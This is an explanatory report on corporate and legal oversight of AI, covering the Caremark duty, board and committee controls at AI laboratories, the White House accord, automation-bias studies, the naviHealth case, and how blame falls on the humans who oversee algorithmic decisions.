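The duty takes its name from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health-care company. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting legal and compliance risks to them. In 2006, Delaware's Supreme Court set out the two ways to breach the duty, according to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026). Directors can utterly fail to put any reporting system in place, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

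*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board accused of having no system for monitoring food safety. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, but no board committee oversaw it and the minutes recorded no discussion of it. Managers had received positive listeria tests and had no set process for telling the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived* (Pusey, 2019) quotes the chief justice, who wrote that the facts alleged supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system to monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance".

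In 2023, the Court of Chancery ruled in a case about McDonald's that senior executives (officers) owe the duty as well. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only her own area, but it includes reporting serious problems upwards. The lender's head of consumer lending could therefore herself face a claim over the unanswered letter. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (Meson, 2026) traces the law from Caremark to McDonald's and concludes that any decision to build or deploy AI triggers the duty.

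These claims rarely succeed, because the shareholders have to show bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in the 1996 case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

Two lawsuits against Boeing's board show the difference a reporting system makes. Shareholders sued after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The court let the case proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. In response to the crashes, Boeing created a board committee on aircraft safety and began having managers present safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in midair because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case in August 2026.

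The shareholders had argued that dozens of updates to the board about manufacturing problems were red flags. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 95 pages of the complaint recited routine reports to the directors. The court refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. It also held that a red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the disaster that follows (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). By that standard, the analysts' letter about people with several jobs would probably count as a red flag, but an article in the lender's board papers about biased algorithms would not.

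The lender's directors therefore have little legal reason to avoid the fuller monthly report. Without any information about the tool, they would look rather like Blue Bell's board, but if they received the report and ordered a test, they would probably avoid liability even if the test came too late. Wachtell Lipton welcomes this protection for directors who make an effort and document it. But because courts look for good faith, a board can satisfy the law with oversight that does not work very well.

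Some claims do get past the first stage. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the court refused to dismiss oversight claims over Teligent, a drug company. In January 2026, the court let shareholders pursue directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a property company, over their response to reports of sexual assault. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* concludes from that ruling that a superficial response to a red flag may not be enough. An executive who promised the analysts to look into their letter but did nothing might be in a similar position.

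Trials are rarer still. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers reached trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) describes the directors as very likely to win, although their testimony about how the company had reported problems surprised the court.

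### Whether courts have applied the duty to AI

No Delaware court had ruled on an AI oversight claim by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have since brought several cases against boards over AI, but none of the three below is about a wrong output that harmed a customer.

Two of the lawsuits, both in federal court in California, concern training data. *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* (Konnath, 2026) reported in August that a shareholder had accused Apple's executives and directors of knowingly using copyrighted material. In November, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) described a similar claim against the board of Google's parent company. That claim also covers voiceprints and misleading statements. The third lawsuit,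 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerns the cost of data centres, as *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks* (Corso, 2026) reported in December.

A claim about outputs would probably depend on whether the directors were taking a business risk or breaking the law. The Boeing ruling lets directors judge how much risk to take, but not disobey clear legal duties. If the lender's board accepted a 3% error rate, that is a business judgement, though perhaps a poor one. If the board knew that using the tool broke a fair-lending law and kept using it, the directors could not defend that decision as a business judgement.

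A board that has never asked about AI may be in more danger. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that companies have adopted AI so quickly that even well-run ones may lack the minimum reporting system, and that scattered checks by operating staff do not amount to one. This is plausible for a lender whose AI tool scores every applicant, since lending is its whole business, but much less so for a company that uses AI to tidy up meeting notes.

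### What boards at AI laboratories can block

At an AI laboratory, the most important decision is often whether to release a model. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or halt a release. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the committee as having the final say on new models, including Astra.

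Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method for training language models on human feedback, joined it in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. It is hard for outsiders to judge the committee this way, because a release it delays in private looks to them like any other delay.

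The committee also depends on what staff send it. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that release cycles had become much shorter and that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. Safety staff can fix more when they join a project early, but the executive above them now has research responsibilities too. The committee therefore has good reason to hear from the safety teams without her in the room, just as the lender's board should hear from its head of risk.

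Anthropic's board, like any board, can overrule or replace the chief executive, so it could stop a release if it heard about it in time. But under the company's policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision on a risk report only after it is made. They can block a decision in advance only in the exceptional case where it requires their approval.

The Trust's main power works more slowly. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority of the company's directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. If directors kept accepting weak risk reports, the trustees could replace the ones they elect, but not in time to stop a model due out next week. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

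### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers that the companies agreed to:

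- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor that assesses the controls
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The committee's position is the most useful part for directors because they get two accounts of the same controls, one from people outside the company, and can ask about any differences. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee must also make sure the company fixes the problems the reports reveal, but neither Business Standard nor Crowell & Moring mentions a power to stop a release. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's.

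The White House met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. An auditor hired in late December would have only a month before that meeting, so the committee will probably have to rely mainly on the company's own account at its first review.

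The accord could still have some legal effect through the duty of oversight. If the directors of a Delaware company ignored an auditor's warning about a particular fault, and that fault then caused a disaster, shareholders would have a much stronger red flag to cite than Boeing's shareholders had. California goes further than the accord by requiring large AI developers to report employees' concerns to their directors.

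The lender has not signed anything. Crowell & Moring notes that the accord's wording covers companies that deploy the most advanced models as well as those that train them, but it is uncertain whether deployers will adopt it.

### Whether directors need to understand AI

One objection is that most directors know too little about AI to judge what they are told. Henderson and Smith write that directors rarely bring direct AI experience from their executive careers. They found that only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed between January and November 2025 that their directors had received education or training on AI. Some companies may train directors without disclosing it, and training doesn't guarantee expertise. Still, 12% is low given that investors told EY they consider rigorous director education important.

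Even an expert can struggle to explain an AI system's result. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell which inputs decided it, which complicates both monitoring the system and working out what went wrong after an incident. If the lender's analysts cannot explain a score, the directors will not be able to either.

Directors have to test whether problems reach someone who can act on them, but they do not have to judge the model. Blue Bell's directors needed to hear about the positive listeria tests, but they did not need to know any microbiology. Similarly, a retired retailer on the lender's board can ask which group of applicants has the highest error rate, why a letter has waited 45 days, and who could switch the tool off tonight. Henderson and Smith consider it a sign of success when directors ask questions about AI that managers cannot answer immediately.

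This reply is convincing for the lender, where the directors could find the defect from a few percentages and a letter. But they would still need to know that a tool can be accurate on average and useless for one group, or they would not ask for results for each group. They would also need to know that a tool can retrain itself overnight, or they would not ask how old the last test is. A short course or an outside adviser could teach them that much.

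This argument is less convincing for AI laboratories. Experts disagree about how to show that a model could not help someone attack a computer network, and counting overrides will not settle the question. A committee that decides on releases probably needs members like Kolter and Christiano, who can tell a weak test from a strong one. The committee also needs staff to send it the test results before the release date.

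## When front-line staff can question and override an output

For each of the 240 overrides in the lender's monthly report, a loan officer had to notice something wrong, find evidence, decide that his judgement was better than the tool's, have permission and time to act, and record his reason. If any of these except the record is missing, the woman with two part-time jobs gets a letter declining her loan. She gets the loan if he does everything but record his reason, but then the risk function doesn't learn about the income defect.

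### Noticing that something is wrong

The officer's screen shows a low score and a low income. Neither looks odd, because many applicants earn little. To notice the defect, he has to see that the applicant's form lists two employers and that the income on the screen comes from only one.

Automation bias makes the officer less likely to question the tool. If he follows its wrong advice and declines the woman, he makes an error of commission. If the tool recommends approving a man with large debts elsewhere, and the officer does not look for them because no warning appears, that is an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors among people using older automated systems, in settings such as aviation, and of automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI.

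How often people catch wrong advice varies widely between experiments. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each, and deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which summarises the study, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists did much better, but still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

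In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in the other 38.

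The resulting automation bias rate is about 7% (38 of 560), but it is not comparable with the mammogram figures, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right, while the radiologists' low scores come only from cases in which it was wrong. The pathology result also shows that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, as is commonly recommended, does not fully protect people. The experts in that study did so, yet on the threshold question their changes of mind did slightly more harm than good.

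Some of the variation probably comes from who takes part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their normal work. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's recommendations properly.

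That explanation does not fit the radiologists, who were reading mammograms, and it may not reassure the lender. A loan officer is an expert doing his own job, but if he handles 200 applications a day, he may come to treat them much as an online worker treats a paid survey.

The tool could make problems easier to notice. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used. One radiologist wanted the system to warn him when it might perform badly, for example because the slices of a scan were too thick or the images differed from its training data. The lender's tool could similarly display "income counted from one employer of two" beside the score.

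Another option is selective prediction, in which the tool gives no output when its uncertainty is too high. An officer who gets no score has to review the application himself. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that the method reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed conditions that were present. Some people may take a missing output to mean that nothing is wrong. The method would not help the woman with two jobs if her score had low uncertainty, which might well happen if the tool doesn't use data on her second employer.

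### Getting evidence

Once the officer suspects the income is wrong, he has to check it. He can do so without understanding how the tool works, by adding up the payslips and comparing the total with the figure on his screen. He is much worse off if the tool shows only that her risk is 71 out of 100, since no document in her file could confirm or refute that number.

One bank loan officer in Lee and colleagues' study used a system that returned answers such as "no" and "refer with caution". When it approved one customer and declined his friend, whose circumstances looked very similar, the officer could not explain why. Bank staff in the study wanted to know which factors had decided the result and what the customer could change. A reason like "declined because monthly income is below the minimum" would tell the customer what needs to change and give the officer a fact to check.

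Staff also need easy access to the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. If the lender stores payslips in a separate system with its own login, it should expect fewer corrections. Showing the payslips next to the income figure may well achieve more than training staff to stay alert.

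### Deciding whose judgement is better

The officer has a good reason to override the tool because he knows something from the payslips that it missed. His reason would be weaker if he only had a feeling that an applicant was honest, since people can also trust their own judgment too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. A manager who looked only at automation bias would have urged these participants to trust the AI less, and some of them would have made more mistakes as a result.

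*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found similar results across a wider range of tasks. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen results where the AI alone did better.

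Overrides can do harm, as the lender's figures show. Its tool makes 1,184 wrong recommendations and 38,816 right ones in a month. Suppose the officers are encouraged to override freely, and they reverse 80% of the wrong recommendations but also 5% of the right ones.

| Applicants | Mistakes by the tool alone | Mistakes after free overriding |
|---|---|---|
| One job | 784 | 2,078 |
| Several jobs | 400 | 100 |
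| Everyone | 1,184 | 2,178 |

The officers in this example are quite good at their job, but their overrides nearly double the number of mistakes. There are about 33 right recommendations for every wrong one, so overriding helps overall only if an officer is more than 33 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. Among people with several jobs, where the tool is wrong half the time, the officers cut mistakes by three-quarters. If they overrode scores only for that group, total mistakes would fall from 1,184 to 884.

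The lender should therefore encourage overrides where the tool is known to be weak or an officer has a fact that it lacks, and discourage them where he has only a hunch. It can also tell officers how their past overrides turned out, but only when they approved an applicant the tool had declined. If an officer declines someone the tool had approved, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid, so an officer who is too suspicious could go on thinking that he has excellent judgement.

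### Who has permission to object

Lee and colleagues found that AI took one of three roles in their interviewees' work, and that workers' power to object depended on the role.

In health care, AI gave suggestions and warnings, but the six doctors interviewed, two of them radiologists, made the final decisions themselves. Evaluating the output, and rejecting it where necessary, was an ordinary part of their job. They complained mostly about the information they received. Experts wanted a brief signal they could check quickly and trainees needed a fuller explanation to learn from, but the systems gave everyone the same information.

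In finance, AI was an arbiter that approved or declined loans, and the five bankers and loan officers had to explain its decisions to customers. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster. The managers thought these circumstances should count, but their systems gave them few ways to add the information or change the result, so they could have evidence of a problem and still be unable to help. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker has to answer for a decision the system made.

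In management, AI directed the work itself. The five interviewees included crew members at a chain whose system allocated shifts and stations, and a recruiting director whose team used the system's recommendation as its starting point. Staff could follow the output without justification, but they had to justify departing from it. The recruiting director said "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

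An override is also the wrong remedy for some of these workers' complaints. One crew member wanted to know why the system kept giving the same colleague the same station. Swapping places for a day would not have told him whether the system was unfair. He needed to see the allocation rules and several weeks of results, and to discuss them with someone who had the power to do so. A supply chain analyst took the opposing view, saying that one person ignoring the system's schedule disrupts everyone else's work. That disruption is a real drawback, and overriding a single loan decision does not cause anything equivalent.

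The study is small, and each role coincides with one type of work, so the doctors' greater freedom may come as much from their profession's standing as from the design of their systems. The distinction between the roles is still useful, because a tool can move from one to another without any change to its software. The lender's tool is officially an assistant, but every Friday the executive asks the team manager to justify overrides that look wrong, and nobody asks her about scores that her officers wrongly accepted. For an officer who worries about being blamed, the tool has started to shift from the role of assistant to the role of manager.

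### The naviHealth case

The best-known dispute over whether staff could disagree with an algorithm in practice concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages care for patients leaving hospital. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020.

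In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured medical staff to cut off payments "in lockstep" with an algorithm, according to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. STAT's series relied on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, as the Online News Association's *Denied by AI* notes.

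The series reported that naviHealth required case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Even when employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

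If this account is accurate, overrides failed at two points. A case manager who thought a patient needed another week could not say so without missing her own target. The physician above her had the authority to agree but sided with the prediction.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, called it "a guide" for planning care and said the lawsuit over it "has no merit", according to Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

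The company gave a fuller answer in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026). It said that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve further care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. Only these physicians can deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and to help decide when to review each case, but they remain responsible for the schedule.

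Both accounts could be partly true. Even if a tool never denies anything, it can influence when someone asks whether a patient should leave. A coordinator who is allowed to approve another week also has little real freedom to do so if her employer measures her against the predicted date.

UnitedHealth's lawyers also wrote that medical directors had never relied on nH Predict to deny care in reviews done before a patient enters a facility, known as prior authorisation. The paragraph they cited, from a sworn declaration by naviHealth vice president Allysia Druga, does not cover what the directors relied on. Druga stated that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a prior authorisation request to a medical director. The directors may have ignored those reports, but the mammogram experiment suggests that ignoring a prediction is difficult.

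Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the contract claims to continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). It must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with a prediction. The court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began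 using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures.

The case is still far from a verdict. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence about insurance premiums. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that expert reports and arguments over whether the families can represent other patients were still to come. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, described the case after that summer as moving towards a decision on that question.

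According to the same newsletter, the common social media claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure does not show how often the tool is wrong, though it does suggest that many people who did not appeal would have won.

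### Finding time and recording the reason

A loan officer does not have time to spend ten minutes checking payslips for every application, but the lender gets only 40 applications a day from people with several jobs, which is four per officer. If the tool flagged those four, he could check them properly in 40 minutes and still have about two and a quarter minutes for each of the others. The flag matters more here than extra staff would, though other kinds of review may be harder to fit in.

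Extra time alone may not help people catch more errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave up correct answers for wrong ones about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. Time pressure did seem to make their estimates less accurate in these cases, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

The officer's last step is to record the specific reason he overrode the score. "Second employer's income missing" takes no longer to write than "officer's judgement", which is useless to anyone reading it later. If the same reason appears in dozens of overrides in a month, the risk function has a good description of the defect.

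A long form would discourage overrides, just as hard-to-find payslips do. The lender could instead offer a short list of reasons with one line for details. It could also ask officers to explain a few randomly chosen scores they accepted, so that agreeing with the tool is not always easier.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers several of these steps. Besides its rules on overriding and stopping, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

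Assessing individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so both articles would apply to a lender that used such a tool in the EU. "Authority" is the most useful word in Article 26, because a lender that trained its loan officers well but punished every override would struggle to show that it had given them any. But the Act sets no minimum time for each case, and a lender could argue that two and a half minutes and a training video amount to the necessary support.

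These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until December 2027, European loan officers cannot rely on either article if their employer ignores their objections.

### American rules on firing and medical decisions

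In October 2025, California's governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026.

From January 2027, businesses must follow the state privacy regulator's separate rules on automated decisions, including decisions to fire people. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who signs whatever the system recommends would not meet that test. Rules that mention only decisions made "solely" by AI are easier to avoid, because an employer can simply have someone sign the system's decisions.

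Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not an AI tool, may decide that care is not medically necessary. The law gives that person no special protection for disagreeing with a tool. An older California law protects health care practitioners from retaliation when they advocate for appropriate care for their patients. It was not written with AI in mind, so a nurse who lost her job for overriding a prediction would have to argue that the override was advocacy.

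### Whether required oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. He argued that the evidence shows people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and rarely know when they are doing either.

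Green's second argument is that if oversight does not work, requiring it gives a false sense of security. A public body can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system. Green would therefore require an institution to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the institution's case.

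One reply is that better design can make oversight work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they treat this as a problem to solve. They define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they divide the work into layers. One person corrects single outputs, while others look for patterns across many cases or enforce legal requirements. At the lender, the loan officer would handle the woman's application and the risk function would look for the defect. This answers Green's first argument only if organisations measure the results, and Gaube and colleagues say that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

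Another reply is that institutions cannot foresee every case. The branch managers in Lee and colleagues' study knew about customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster, which tests before launch might not have covered. If a bank removed human review altogether, those customers would lose the only people who might have noticed their circumstances. Green objects to using human review as a reason to trust a system, but he does not ask for its removal. His objection is strongest where an organisation has little other evidence that the system is safe.

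The lender could test its oversight by adding scores it knows are wrong to the officers' queues and counting how many the officers catch. It would have to stop any letters based on those scores before they go out. The monthly report is already discouraging, since the officers caught at most one mistake in five. By Green's standard, the head of consumer lending cannot defend the tool to the board by saying that a loan officer checks every decision.

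## Who is blamed for a wrong output, and how that changes behaviour

Green expects whoever oversees an algorithm to be blamed for its errors. At the lender, the loan officer would be an easy target because his name is on the letter to the woman with two jobs, and her payslips were in the file. Other people designed and approved the tool months earlier, in meetings she knows nothing about.

### The moral crumple zone

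Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes most of the moral or legal blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it. This can happen without anyone planning it.

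One of Elish's cases is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary report from federal investigators described how Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking might have prevented the crash, but it did not work while Uber's software was driving.

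Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Police believed she had been streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame. But Elish questions the job Uber gave her. Decades of research on pilots had shown that people pay less attention as automation does more of the work, and that they are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Someone at Uber designed a job that depended on her staying attentive and taking over suddenly. A person in a moral crumple zone can therefore make a real mistake and still get more of the blame than their control over the outcome justifies.

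Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers and lawsuits blamed the machine or its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known of the fault, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents also became public slowly, after months of investigation. By this reasoning, the loan officer is in a worse position than the technicians, because he could have found the mistake by adding up two sets of payslips.

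Elish chose famous accidents and focused on how the press and official reports described them, so the cases cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments can at least test whether people tend to blame the human when they have no evidence about who made the mistake.

### Dividing the blame between a person and an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, all set in a bank. Participants read about a team of two that assessed loan applications. For some participants, the team was a person and an AI system, and for others it was two people. In the story, an audit found the team responsible for an error, but nothing indicated which member had caused it.

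Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between a person, who was either the participant or a fictional employee, and that person's teammate. The score was the person's share, with 100 meaning all of the responsibility, including when the teammate was also human.

| Study | Participants | Error | Who the person was | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
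| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 in both versions | Falsified client finances | Employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | As above | Wrong file numbers | Employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Discriminatory lending | Employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | As above | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

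In every comparison, participants put more responsibility on the person when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to about 14 points. The largest difference may be nearer 13, because the paper gives one of the figures behind it as both 65.6 and 64.6. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Participants also took more responsibility themselves, although people usually look for someone else to blame.

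In the first study, participants with an AI teammate still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. Their scores also varied more than those of participants with a human teammate. Some bank staff could therefore blame themselves for the income defect while others in the same job blame the tool.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the difference by perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to be to choose what to do. In the second study, participants rated who had more independence, more say over the work and more opportunity to decide without consulting anyone. They saw the employee as much more autonomous when working with an AI than with a human colleague, and this accounted statistically for a little under half of the difference in blame. Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not make participants feel significantly less valuable,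 and their view of how much of a mind the teammate had did not predict whom they blamed.

If this explanation is right, people may hold the loan officer responsible because they assume he was free to disagree with the tool, even though his workload and the executive's Friday questions discourage it. A clear record of who may override a score, and how much time they have, could help an investigator judge whether he was as free to disagree as people assumed.

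The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. The researchers also did not preregister the studies by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data.

All four studies asked people recruited online to imagine a mistake at a bank, so nobody risked a job or had to face a customer. Participants could also use the sliders to blame only two parties, which excluded the manager who set the workload, the executive who bought the system and the developer that built it. Real investigators can blame any of them, so the studies cannot show whether the nearest human would still take most of the blame.

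### When people blame the machine

Other studies have found that people shift blame towards machines. In *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car*, Gill (2020) asked people to judge a situation where protecting a car's occupant meant harming a pedestrian. Participants considered the harm more acceptable when an autonomous vehicle made the decision than when they imagined driving an ordinary car, and they attributed responsibility to the vehicle.

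Perceived autonomy could reconcile the two sets of results. Gill's autonomous vehicle made the decision alone and seemed to choose for itself, while the bank's AI shared the work with a person and did not seem to choose for itself. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that earlier research mostly treated the human and the machine as separate, or treated the human as a mere recipient of the machine's output. When the two work as a team, people have to divide the responsibility between them, and they look for the member that had a real choice.

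That suggests blame could shift as a tool's role changes. If the lender let the tool send declines without an officer, people might blame the tool or the company behind it. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that giving an AI broad authority might reverse their effect, but they have not tested this.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Even if blame is unfair, an employer might hope that the prospect of it makes staff more careful. People are often not careful enough with automated aids. In a simulated flight task that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, an automated aid gave each student six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions, and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce,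 compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid.

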